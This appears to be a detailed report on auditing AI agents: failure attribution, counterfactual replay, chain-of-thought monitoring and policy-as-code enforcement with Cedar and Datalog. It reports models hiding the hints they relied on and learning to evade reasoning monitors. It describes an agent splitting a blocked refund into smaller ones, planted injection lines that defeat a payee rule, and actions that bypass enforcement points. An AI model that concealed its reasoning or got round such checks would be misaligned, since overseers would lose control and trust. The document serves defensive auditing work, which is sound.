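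Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. Of these runs, 126 come from automatically assembled teams of agents and have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent about 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per run, marking the agent and step responsible for each failure. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels rest on the experts' judgment of what would have happened if the mistakes had been corrected, since nobody reran the tasks to check.

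Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to find the same steps. They gave it the whole log at once, gave it one step at a time, or had it repeatedly choose which half of the log contained the mistake. GPT-4o was best at naming the responsible agent when it had the whole log (53.5% correct). It was best at finding the exact step when it saw one step at a time, but was then correct only 14.2% of the time. On the short runs, GPT-4o with the whole log did worse than random guessing.

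Those figures are now out of date. Liao and colleagues also used GPT-4o, but had it trace the information used at each step backwards from the visible failure. It then worked forwards, marking where an error entered, spread or disappeared. It also looked for loops in which agents repeated themselves without progress. This left at most four candidates, and the model judged which correction would have made the run succeed. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also builds a graph of which steps depended on which. In one example, an agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, another agent misread it at step 16, and the wrong count appeared in the answer at step 19. The program chose step 16, as the human experts had.

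Newer models also do much better without such methods. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, asked five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic to name the step that caused the failure.

| Approach | Exact step, short runs | Exact step, long runs | Exact step, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best prompt without the task's correct answer | 16.6% | 8.8% | not given |
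| Liao and colleagues | 50.0% | 32.8% | not given |
| Zheng and colleagues, five recent models | 43–52% | 25–39% | not given |
| Deng and colleagues, best model | not given | not given | 52.7% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long runs appear to come from only 28 logs, so one log moves the score by more than three points. It is still clear that results have improved since 2025 and that the error rate remains about half.

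Scores are much higher on a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's makers took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the 12,326 runs that then failed. Deng and colleagues found the exact step of the error in 80.3% of a sample of 300, and *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes the benchmark's single-agent runs as nearly solved. The labels are more reliable than expert opinion because inserting the error is known to have changed the outcome. But the inserted errors are also easier to find. When simply given the whole log, the same model found 69.7% of them in the sample of 300, compared with 17.9% of the natural errors in Who&When. A company's real failures are probably more like the natural ones.

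An auditor may also want a list of everything that went wrong in a run. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight AI models could produce such a list, using 148 traces from research and programming tasks in which human experts had labelled 841 errors. The models had to give the location and category of each error. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines the joint score as the share of a model's reported errors that match a human label in both location and category. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 18.3% on the research traces and 5.0% on the programming traces, or about 11% overall.

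Length was part of the difficulty, since the programming traces averaged over 600,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Nearly all the models also scored zero at recognising when an agent had lost track of its context or instructions, which is roughly what happened at noon in the invented shop. *AgentCompass* (2025) later reported correctly locating 65.7% of errors in the research traces and 25.0% in the programming traces, in its makers' own test, compared with Gemini's 54.6% and 23.8%. Many of the labelled errors would not interest an auditor, since about 42% concern formatting or failures to follow instructions, some of them trivial.

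These tools seem good enough to suggest where to look. Deng and colleagues' program came within three steps of the labelled step in 71.7% of the Who&When runs, which could save much of the reading in a log of 130 steps. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that even the weak early methods could identify the agent that failed most often across many runs. But a tool that is wrong about half the time is too unreliable to justify disciplining an employee or blaming a supplier over one refund.

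Asking only which decision was wrong may also be too narrow, since an auditor could miss where the trouble began. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the decisive step from the origin, which is the earliest deviation that led to the failure. It classified the origin as a decision in only 40 of the 95 failed runs it analyzed, most of which came from Who&When.

### Rerunning the decision

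Most of these programs ask a model to imagine what a correction would have done. A better test is to make the correction and run the agent again, which is called counterfactual replay. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should run this test. The experimenter restores the exact state before the action and continues with the same agent, changing only the feature of its history that is claimed to be the cause. The paper criticises an earlier study, HORIZON, which used a language model to sort the causes of failure in more than 3,100 runs but never resumed a run from the middle.

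Agents vary from run to run, so a failed run may succeed the second time without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a control for this. The experimenters restore the state before a chosen step, replace the agent's action and let the agent continue several times. They compare the results with those of a placebo, in which they repeat the agent's original action.

In the invented case, suppose the auditor uses a test copy of the shop's systems to restore the agent to its state just before 15:15. With the original noon summary, the agent pays the third refund in 18 of 20 reruns (90%). The auditor then puts the daily limit back into the summary, changing nothing else, and the agent pays in 4 of 20 reruns (20%). The estimated effect of the missing limit is therefore 70 percentage points. With only 20 reruns of each version, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 48 to 92 points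 using the normal approximation.

This is an average over reruns, but the auditor wants to know what happened on one particular Tuesday. With the faulty summary, 90 runs in 100 fail, and at most 20 of those would have failed with the limit restored. So at least 70 of the 90 failures, or 78%, depended on the missing limit. If the reruns resemble the original, there is at least a 78% chance that the shop would have avoided the third refund had the summary included the limit. The four refunds that the agent paid despite the limit still need another explanation, such as the customer's message.

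The hard part is making the rerun resemble the original. The company that supplies the model may have changed or withdrawn it since Tuesday. Outside systems will have changed too, and the auditor can't use the live ones, because the 22 refunds in this experiment would have cost the invented shop $8,800. Replaying the recorded tool results avoids that, but only until the agent makes a request it didn't make on Tuesday, which has no recorded result. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines which reconstructed runs are faithful enough to use, with randomness and hidden state as the main obstacles. The leftover cache in Shah and Kathrotia's examples is one kind of hidden state. The paper studies a simulated set of apps, and a real company's systems are likely to be harder to restore.

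Some causes act only together. Suppose the invented agent pays the third refund only if the limit is missing and the customer also asks for an exception. Removing either cause would prevent the refund, so testing each separately would show two large effects, which could add up to more than 100 percentage points. If either cause were enough alone, removing just one would change nothing, and separate tests would miss both. To distinguish these cases, the auditor has to test all four combinations of the two causes, which takes 80 reruns at 20 each. Four suspected causes have 16 combinations and would take 320 reruns. That is practical for a short refund conversation, but perhaps not for an agent that works for hours.

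A successful correction also doesn't prove where the fault lay, as *ReplayRCA* points out. If the agent had asked a manager at 15:15, the manager would probably have refused the refund whatever had gone wrong earlier. Replay doesn't establish who is answerable for a cause, either. Shah and Kathrotia treat legal and organisational responsibility as a separate matter, and cite an analysis of teams of people and agents in which no rule for dividing responsibility could meet four basic requirements at once beyond a certain level of autonomy and mutual influence.

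### When the logs are missing

An auditor can't replay a run if nobody kept a record of it. For systems in which several agents write one text, Nian and colleagues have developed implicit execution tracing, which aims to recover which agent wrote which part from the text alone. The company has to set it up in advance. As each agent writes, the software slightly alters the probabilities of its next words in a pattern that depends on a secret key. Someone with the key can later look for each agent's pattern in the finished text.

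In the main settings, the method scored between 0.818 and 0.867 at identifying which agent wrote each token, where 1 is perfect. Even if it were perfect, the method would not show what the agent had read or why it wrote the text. It could help with a disputed report or email, but it would be of little use for the invented refunds, where the disputed act is a payment.

### Is the chain of thought evidence of motive?

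Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Advocates of "reasoning forensics" want companies to keep this text and examine it for the agent's reasons. Their case is fairly strong. Samanta argued in his ISACA article that auditors need to explain why an action occurred, and a tool call contains a customer number and an amount but no reason. The model also writes its chain of thought before it acts, whereas an explanation requested on Wednesday is a reconstruction. If the invented agent had written at 15:15 that the customer had already received $800 and deserved an exception, the auditor would have a useful lead.

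Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, found that monitors with access to an agent's chain of thought detected misbehaviour better than monitors with access only to its actions. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. They rated most of the leading models they tested as fairly but not perfectly monitorable.

Detecting misbehaviour across many runs is easier than establishing why an agent took one particular action. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's suggested answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had very probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained a model on questions where following a wrong hint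 earned a high score. The model learned to follow the hint almost every time, but mentioned it in fewer than 2% of its answers in five of six versions of the experiment.

These models are from early 2025, and a quiz question needs less reasoning than a long task. A model that has to plan several steps may be less able to leave the important ones out of its text. But the experiment resembles the cases an auditor cares about, because an approval or refusal can also depend on one detail in the prompt.

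Zheng and colleagues found another gap between what a model writes and what it contains. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of small models as the models read failure logs. For one model, Qwen 7B, the classifier identified the step that caused the failure in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model contains the information but its answers don't reflect it. That conclusion may be too strong, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples and could have learned patterns that the model never uses. Still, the result is another reason not to treat a model's text as a full account of its internal state.

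The reasoning text may also become less informative as models change. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its leading model, is harder to monitor. Models can learn to evade monitors that read their reasoning. A company may also never receive the original text. For example, the Codex transcripts that Kim and colleagues used contained only summaries of the reasoning, and only in some cases.

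An auditor should therefore treat the chain of thought roughly like a statement from a witness who may be mistaken or leave things out. The details in it are often better evidence than the reasons. If the invented agent mentioned the earlier $800, that would be good evidence that its input contained the earlier refunds, and the auditor could check the recorded prompt. If it gave the customer's distress as its reason, the auditor could test this by rerunning the decision without the distress. An omission is weaker evidence, because a model that never mentions the daily limit may still have had it in its input. An innocent explanation can't clear the agent either. If a finding about motive depends on the chain of thought alone, the auditor should report it as a possibility, and no one should lose a job or a contract because of it.

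## How is a written policy expressed as code and checked?

An auditor can establish that an agent broke a rule without knowing the agent's motive, as long as the rule is precise enough to check. But a rule that exists only as an instruction to the model is easily lost. In the invented refund case, the $1,000 daily limit was only a sentence in the model's input, so nothing prevented the third refund after the noon summary omitted that sentence.

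### Rules in instruction files

Developers often give coding agents standing instructions in a text file, some of which are security rules. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code. For each security rule, Yan checked whether the product's documentation describes a built-in control that would apply the whole rule without extra code. Shah and Kathrotia cite Yan's finding that 84–96% of these rules had no matching control in the agent's software.

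Claude Code's permission settings can block particular commands, so they can express a rule against running `rails credentials`. No setting corresponds to a rule against committing secrets, because the settings check commands and file paths, not whether a file contains a password.

Yan's software picked out 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classed 870 of them as security rules and found a matching control for 144 (16.6%). Two security practitioners then independently labelled a sample of 180 without seeing the model's answers. By their strict standard, 4.4% of the rules had a match (95% confidence interval 2.6–6.7%). By a looser standard, which one of them had used, the share was 14.3%. Partial matches explain most of the difference. For example, a setting can block all publishing of a software package, but it can't allow publishing only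 when the team is making a release.

The share of rules that nobody enforces could be higher or lower than 84–96%, because Yan didn't check whether teams had switched on the matching controls or written their own checks for the other rules. The search also missed about a third of the security rules in a sample of 50 files, and the projects were mostly young and little known. The study does show that a developer can't tell from the wording which rules have a matching control, since rules with "never" and rules with "do not" had matches about equally often.

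Instructions to the model are still worth writing. Yan cites a finding that removing one sentence about an agent's scope raised its rate of out-of-scope actions from 0% to 17.1%. But an instruction only makes a breach less likely, and a company will usually want a stronger safeguard for a limit on payments.

### From a tool call to a decision

A company can enforce a rule that has no built-in control by adding a policy engine. Suppose the invented shop had one when the model proposed the third refund at 15:15. The harness would hold the call at the enforcement point, where an action waits for the engine's decision. It would then build a request containing the agent, the action, the customer and any other context the rules need, such as the amount. The policy engine would compare the request with the rules and return allow or deny. The harness would run the refund tool if the call was allowed.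 If the call was denied, the harness would refuse it and usually send the model the reason.

In either case, the harness writes an entry to the log. To support an audit, the entry should contain the request exactly as the engine received it, the version of the rules, the decision, and which rules produced it. It should also record what the harness did next, because the harness could run the tool despite a denial.

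Common agent software does less than this by default. Shah and Kathrotia cite an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the arguments of each call by default. Such a framework could block the invented agent from using the refund tool, but a developer would have to write more code to cap a refund at $500.

Telling the model why a call failed lets it request a missing approval, but can also lead to workarounds. If the engine blocks a $600 refund, the model may try two $300 refunds, each of which would pass.

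### The refund rule in Cedar

Open Policy Agent is a widely used open-source policy engine whose rules are written in the Rego language. Cedar, developed by Amazon, is a policy language with its own engine. Companies use both mainly to decide which people and programs may access which resources, but both engines can check an agent's tool calls in the same way.

Cedar denies every request that no rule permits. If a permission and a prohibition both match, the prohibition applies, regardless of the order of the rules. In Rego, the policy writer makes these choices and normally has to write a line that makes denial the default. An auditor reading a Rego file should look for that line.

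In Cedar, the invented shop's limit on a single refund could be:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"refund-agent",
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
when { context.amount <= 50000 };
```

This policy lets the refund agent issue a refund of up to 50,000 cents to any customer. The "principal" is whoever is acting, and the "resource" is the customer's account. The amounts are in cents because Cedar's ordinary numbers are whole numbers.

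This rule permits all three refunds on Tuesday, because the engine receives an amount of 40,000 each time and keeps no memory of earlier requests. The daily limit needs a running total, which the harness can look up in the payment ledger and add to the request:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"IssueRefund",
  resource
)
unless {
  context has refundedToday &&
  context.refundedToday + context.amount <= 100000
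};
```

This means nobody may issue a refund unless the request includes the amount the customer has already received today and the new total is no more than $1,000. At 10:02 the total would be $400 and at 11:40 it would be $800, so the prohibition doesn't apply. At 15:15 the total would be $1,200, so the prohibition overrides the permission and the harness refuses the refund.

The phrase `context has refundedToday` stops a request that lacks the running total from bypassing the prohibition. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. Without the phrase, such a request would cause an error, Cedar would skip the prohibition, and the permission would allow the refund. The shop could also prevent this by checking every request against a schema that makes the field required.

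The harness has to take the total from the ledger, because a total the model supplied could be wrong for the same reason the noon summary was. It also has to reserve the amount of one refund before it checks the next. Suppose the customer has received $400 and two more requests for $400 arrive together. If the harness looks up the total for both before paying either, each check gives $800 and both refunds go through.

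### Rules that depend on history

A running total is the simplest way to give an engine some history. It keeps the rule short, but moves much of the policy into the ordinary code that calculates the total. An auditor who reads only the Cedar file can't tell whether `refundedToday` resets at midnight or covers the last 24 hours. If a customer receives $400 refunds at 22:00, 23:00 and 01:00, the third breaches the policy only if the total covers the last 24 hours.

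Temporal logic puts the history into the rule itself. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, use it for rules such as

□ ∀a. (destructive(a) → ♦ approved(a)).

The square means "always" and the diamond means "at some earlier time", so the whole formula means that somebody must have approved any destructive action before an agent takes it. The "metric" version of the logic adds time limits. One such rule allows no more than two adjustments of a device within six hours, and another requires consent less than 24 hours old before an agent exports data. MonPoly, an existing program that checks logs against such formulas, returned different results for identical actions when only the time between events differed. For the shop's daily limit, a formula would add up the refunds to one customer over the last 24 hours, so the choice of period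 would be visible in the rule.

Sometimes an auditor needs to know what an action depended on as well as what came before it. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system called FORGE that records history as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a point in the graph, with arrows to the later events that may have depended on it. The rules are in Datalog, a language for deriving new facts from known ones. One rule is:

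```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

One rule blocks an action that sends something outside the company if the action depends on both untrusted input and confidential data. Other rules pass the labels "tainted" and "secret" from each item to whatever depends on it. An email based on a summary of an untrusted document is therefore still tainted, however many steps separate the email from the document.

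The graph can also be used to enforce the order of work. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' examples, a coding agent may publish its changes only after a security scan has covered every recent edit. A scan that ran before an edit doesn't count, because no arrow leads from the edit to the scan. Another rule adds up the lines changed since the last successful scan and blocks further edits when the total passes 1,000. The shop's daily limit could take the same form, with dollars in place of lines. But FORGE has no built-in way to represent time, so someone would have to write code to handle dates. The shop would also have to supply any refunds from separate conversations as outside data.

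Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on 164 simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a retailer. Three models attempted each task four times with enforcement and four times without, always with the written policy in their prompts. With enforcement, average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. GPT-5.2 gained most, from 63.0% to 77.5% on the airline tasks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly worse with enforcement in both domains. These scores measure whether the task ended correctly, so they don't count the breaches that FORGE prevented. They suggest that blocking an agent need not make it less useful, probably because the agent receives a reason and can correct itself.

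Enforcement reduced task completion more in a test with planted instructions. FORGE's own policy cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 0.9%, but the agent completed only 62.5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 83.7% without FORGE. A stricter policy that blocked important actions after any contact with untrusted content lowered task completion to 33.2%. The graph records what may have influenced an action, including text in the model's input that had no effect on it, so rules based on the graph can block harmless work.

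Palumbo and colleagues say that FORGE formally guarantees compliance with the coded policy. They state that the guarantee assumes every relevant action passes through the enforcement point and the facts the engine receives are true. Both conditions are hard to ensure in a working company, and I expect an auditor to spend more time on them than on the logic.

Two other systems, AgentSpec and Progent, mainly check the current tool call. An AgentSpec rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments. According to Shah and Kathrotia, a language model drafts and updates Progent's rules, but ordinary software checks each call against them. A program that tests logical formulas also detects updates that would widen the agent's permissions, which then need approval. Kekatos and colleagues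 note that some AgentSpec rules take account of history and that a determined programmer could extend the system. For the invented refunds, the simplest approach in either system would be to supply the running total from outside, as with Cedar.

### Running the rules over old traces

A company can also use policy written as code to audit past tool calls. The auditor converts each recorded call into the request that the policy engine would have received, restores the context from that moment, and runs the engine to get a decision. If the trace lacks a field that a rule needs, the auditor cannot determine from the record whether the call complied with that rule.

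For the invented Tuesday, the auditor would check the refunds against two sets of rules. The rules in force that day contained only the $500 limit and permit all three refunds. With the daily limit added, the engine permits two refunds and denies the third. If the shop did have an engine, it applied its rules correctly, and the fault was the missing daily limit.

The engine also needs the context as it was at the time of each request. An auditor who gave it Wednesday's total of $1,200 for every request would find three violations instead of one. A replay also can't show exactly what would have happened with the rule in place. Suppose the customer had received a fourth refund of $100. The replay would flag it because it brought the total to $1,300. But if the engine had blocked the third refund, the fourth would have brought the total to only $900, which is within the limit.

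Kekatos and colleagues tried this approach on thousands of recordings. The recordings came from public benchmarks, not from companies. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and STAC, contain attacks on agents, and a third, R-Judge, contains agent records with labels for safe and unsafe conduct. The researchers wrote five general rules, each of which required an earlier approval for one type of risky action:

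- deleting or cancelling something
- switching off a protection
- making a payment
- sending data to others
- changing a device or its settings

MonPoly flagged 347 of the 483 STAC attacks (71.8%). On AgentDojo, where the recorded agent used GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). They did poorly on R-Judge, flagging 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Much of the harm in R-Judge comes from what the agent wrote, such as bad advice, which rules about types of action can't detect.

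Missing data explains most of the false alarms. Explicit approvals were recorded in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of the 483 STAC attacks and 2 of the 571 R-Judge records. If a log never contains approvals, a rule against unapproved payments flags every payment. None of the recordings had real timestamps either. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the five rules together flagged 97.4% of the successful attacks, but also 79.2% of the harmless runs.

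In AgentDojo, the user sends one message at the start and has no later chance to approve anything, so approvals could not have occurred. For comparison, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which the agent must ask before it changes a record. In 1,039 of its 1,980 recordings (52.5%), the user clearly gave permission before the agent made a change. The finding that logs rarely contain approvals therefore applies to attack benchmarks, and a company's own logs may contain them much more often. The τ-bench users gave permission in ordinary messages, however, so an auditor who searched only the tool calls would have missed every approval.

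A more specific rule flagged a bank payment only if the payee had not appeared earlier in the account's records as a sender or recipient. It flagged 6 of 25 harmless banking runs, while the general payment rule flagged 11. It also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0% compared with 79.2%. The sample of harmless runs is small, but false alarms also fell across 700 harmless banking runs pooled from many models.

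The specific rule accepted any text formatted like an account record, so an attacker could plant one line that made the attacker's account look familiar. Such a line defeated the rule in 94% of the banking attacks it had flagged. Kekatos and colleagues then changed the rule to trust a payee only if the details came in reply to a lookup the agent had made. None of the planted lines worked against the new version, and it detected as many attacks as before. An attacker who controlled the lookup tool could still defeat it.

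The researchers did not run any agents, so the study can't show how an agent would have reacted to being blocked. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule was broken before the final harmful call, which is early enough to be useful if somebody is watching. They argue that most of the detection so far needs no temporal logic, since a list of risky keywords would give the same results on these logs. They propose that future recordings include twelve fields per event, including the time, the approval, the source of the data and the state of the system before and after.

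### Reviewing a rule set

An auditor can begin by comparing the written policy with the coded rules. Each rule should have an owner and a reference to the clause it implements. When a language model has translated a policy into rules, Palumbo and colleagues check that every clause has at least one rule and that every rule has a basis in some clause. An auditor can check rules written by a person in the same way. In the invented shop, the auditor would immediately find that the $1,000 limit had no rule.

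A coded rule can also be weaker than the policy clause it implements. In Palumbo and colleagues' airline test, the policy required the agent to get the customer's confirmation before changing a reservation. Their coded rule accepted any confirmation from earlier in the conversation, even one for a different reservation. An auditor would find this only by reading how the code defines "confirmed".

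Tests should cover the exact limits and some inputs that nobody expects. For the two Cedar rules above, they could include these:

| Refund requested | Already refunded today | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|
| $500.00 | $0 | Allow |
| $500.01 | $0 | Deny |
| $400 | $600 | Allow |
| $400 | $800 | Deny |
| $400 | Not supplied | Deny |
| −$400 | $800 | Deny |

The rules fail the last test because Cedar would allow a refund with a negative amount, which is below $500 and lowers the running total. If the payment system recorded such a refund without taking the money back, the customer's total would fall to $400, and the customer could receive another $600 in refunds. The shop should add a condition that the amount is above zero.

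The code that prepares data for the engine also needs tests. An early version of Kekatos and colleagues' software treated any tool name containing "ack", for "acknowledge", as an approval. Those letters also occur in "slack", so a call that invited somebody to a Slack workspace counted as an approval and switched off the rules for the rest of the run. Correcting this and a related error raised detection on AgentDojo from 61.6% to 70.1%. The researchers also ran the STAC data through four checking programs, which all flagged the same number of attacks. This agreement is good evidence that the programs apply the formula correctly, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the data they shared.

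The version history should show which rules were in force at the time of each decision, who changed them and who approved the change. Auditors should check exceptions especially carefully. If the invented shop raised the refund limit to $800 for the holidays, the auditor would look for who authorised the increase and when it was due to end. Without an end date, the higher limit could stay in force indefinitely, even though nobody had approved it as a permanent rule.

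Some mistakes appear only when the auditor reads several rules together. If the shop added a Cedar rule permitting refunds of up to $300 for new customers, it would have no effect, because the existing rule already permits $500 for everybody. Cedar allows a refund if at least one rule permits it and none prohibits it, so a stricter limit has to be written as a prohibition. A rule permitting $2,000 a day for loyal customers would also fail while the $1,000 prohibition applied to them. Cedar would refuse the extra refunds, and the shop might not notice the conflict until a customer complained. Palumbo and colleagues note that software can search Datalog rules for contradictions and redundancies before a company uses them, although it may miss some problems when rules refer to themselves.

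An engine that checks proposed actions also can't detect an action that never happens. If the shop's policy requires the agent to explain every refused refund within a day, an agent that doesn't explain one makes no call for the engine to block. Shah and Kathrotia cite a test of coding agents in which unfulfilled duties outnumbered forbidden actions. The auditor should therefore ask whether a separate program searches the log for overdue duties.

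Finally, the auditor looks for actions that bypass the enforcement point. FORGE checks tool calls and common types of web request, but an agent that can run its own code may be able to open a network connection that avoids these checks. In one of Palumbo and colleagues' tests, the attacks that still succeeded involved the agent's final answer, which FORGE didn't check. In the invented shop, the agent might send money through a store-credit or price-correction tool that has no refund rule. It might also promise a customer a refund in writing, which could be expensive even if the engine later blocks the payment.

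The most direct test is to compare the payment ledger with the engine's log. Every refund should have a matching decision to allow it, with the same customer and amount. A refund with no decision bypassed the engine, and a refund that followed a denial means that the harness did not enforce the denial.

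## Can language models translate policies into code reliably?

A programmer could probably write and test the invented shop's two refund rules in an afternoon. A real company's policy may contain hundreds of rules, and somebody has to change the code whenever the policy changes. Several research groups have therefore tried having a language model write the code, while ordinary software still decides on each tool call. The results so far suggest that models can produce useful drafts. But the drafts often contain serious mistakes, which the software then applies to every customer.

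### How much of a policy can become code

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined policies for an airline's customer-service agent, a car's voice assistant, and an assistant that works with medical records. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent's behaviour couldn't satisfy. They then judged whether ordinary code could enforce each of the remaining 126 requirements.

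| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 |
| Car | 18 | 17 |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) |

A simple check, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it, was enough for 88 of the 93 (95%). The other five, all in the medical policy, needed rules about the order of events or the flow of information. Most companies with policies like these could therefore do without temporal logic.

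The requirements that were hard to write as code were mostly about how the agent talks or how it interprets people. For example, the airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, and code can't reliably determine whether a complaint amounts to a request. The airline could block compensation until the customer replies with the single word "compensation". That rule would be easy to enforce, but it would change the policy and anger customers.

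Hong and colleagues coded by hand only 23 of the medical policy's original 88 rules. This is weak evidence that hand-writing doesn't scale, because 31 of the rules were out of scope, another 23 could not be enforced by code, and one was already in the software. The remaining ten needed medical knowledge that the team lacked, such as the right dosage units for each drug. A language model might supply the units quickly, but somebody with medical training would still have to check them.

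The number of candidate rules that the researchers never examined is better evidence. A language model wrote 50 of the 88 rules directly, and the other 38 came from an automated hazard analysis. That analysis produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and the researchers sampled only 4% of them to keep the work manageable. A hospital that took the whole list seriously would have to sort through thousands of candidates, even if many overlap.

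The effort seems worthwhile. An agent using GPT-5 broke at least one rule that could be written as code in 20% of the airline runs when the policy was only in its prompt. When code enforced those rules, the agent completed 70% of the airline tasks, up from 68%, and 72% of the car tasks, up from 59%.

### A generator and two critics

In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) gave the same 88-rule medical policy to a pipeline that writes rules in Cedar. Ordinary software first turns the descriptions of the agent's tools into a schema that lists the possible actions and each action's fields. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, then drafts the rules from the schema, the agent's instructions and the policy.

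Two critics examine the draft. The "hard" critic is Cedar's checking software, which looks for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, rules that can never apply and rules that conflict. The "soft" critic is a smaller language model that compares the rules with the original text to check whether the meaning matches. Both send the problems they find back to the generator, which revises the draft.

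If a draft for the invented shop misspelled the field for the customer's earlier refunds, the hard critic would catch the error. It would accept a daily limit of $10,000 instead of $1,000, because the rule would still be valid Cedar. Only the soft critic could catch that mistake, but it is a language model and can misread the policy for the same reasons as the model that wrote the rule.

Mondl and colleagues tested the finished rules by replaying recorded runs from MedAgentBench, the benchmark behind the medical policy. They did not run live agents with the rules in force.

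### What a high block rate measures

In the unmodified version of the benchmark, where the agent sends raw requests to the records system, the rules blocked 91 of 300 runs, including all 89 in which the agent tried to write to the records. Mondl and colleagues see this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-written rules do.

They also state that their block rate is consistently higher than the share of runs that Hong and colleagues counted as unsafe, but their own table contradicts this. In the unmodified version, Hong and colleagues counted 117 of all 300 runs (39.0%) as unsafe under their narrower rules, while the new rules blocked 91 (30.3%). If both teams used the same recordings, the broader rules let through at least 26 runs that the narrower ones would have caught. The block rate was also lower on the unmodified version's attack tasks (72.0% compared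 with 78.0%), though it was higher in the other four comparisons.

The larger problem is that a block rate doesn't show whether the blocks were right. A rule forbidding all writes would also have blocked all 89 runs. The 300 tasks were ordinary clinical work, not designed to provoke violations, and some required a write, such as a medication order. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that they measured coverage and not the agent's usefulness. They do not report how many of the blocked writes were legitimate.

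The rules, published in full, give some reason for doubt. Two rules that require confirmation before a write each fired 416 times. Both check the same flag, which is true only if the agent has restated the patient's identity and the user has just confirmed it. Both rules fire whenever the flag is false, so the two counts are one finding.

Another rule fired 280 times because it blocks any order for a service with a stated priority other than "stat", the medical term for "immediately". This is nearly the opposite of the written policy, under which the agent should mark an order as urgent only if the user says so. The rule came from Hong and colleagues' software, not from the policy. Mondl and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 4.7, copy it along with other extra restrictions to make the comparison fair. A different rule, from the policy, forbids "stat" unless the user asked for urgency.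 Under the two rules together, the agent can place a routine order only by leaving the priority blank.

According to the labels in the published files, 19 of the 39 prohibitions come from the policy and 20 from Hong and colleagues' software. One prohibition can cover several requirements, but Mondl and colleagues don't give a count, so it is unclear whether the pipeline turned more than 23 of the 88 rules into code. The files also begin with a rule that permits everything, so the agent is allowed to do anything the translation failed to prohibit.

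### Rules that can never work

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, studied what goes wrong when software enforces a model's rules exactly as written. Their compiler, NOMOS, works in four passes:

1. Ordinary software splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It does this five times, so that the compiler can later drop proposals without majority support.
3. Ordinary software checks each proposal against the agent's list of tools, and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
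4. Ordinary software writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

In the second pass, the model must choose a condition from a fixed list and name the tools that the condition should block. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the flight-change tool when the condition `cabin_is_basic_economy` is true. When an earlier version let the model write rules freely, it reversed some of them and blocked the permitted case. The fixed list ended that error, but a person still has to write the list by hand, which contains 34 conditions for three kinds of business, along with the code that evaluates each condition.

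The third pass found a rule that blocked the lookups needed to satisfy it. The retail policy requires the agent to identify the customer at the start of each conversation. The model proposed blocking every tool until the agent had done so, including the two that look customers up by email address or by name and zip code. Only those two tools can identify a customer, so the agent could never have served anyone. The software finds this defect by comparing the tools a rule blocks with the tools that can satisfy its condition. It repaired the rule by removing the two lookup tools from the blocked list.

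| Defect | Airline (79 proposals) | Retail (53 proposals) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks a tool needed to satisfy the rule | 0 | 4 |
| Demands confirmation just to read data | 5 | 0 |
| Needs an argument that the tool doesn't take | 8 | 1 |
| Sets a condition that no available tool can satisfy | 5 | 0 |
| Applies to every tool and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| All repaired or rejected for these defects | 29 (37%) | 7 (13%) |

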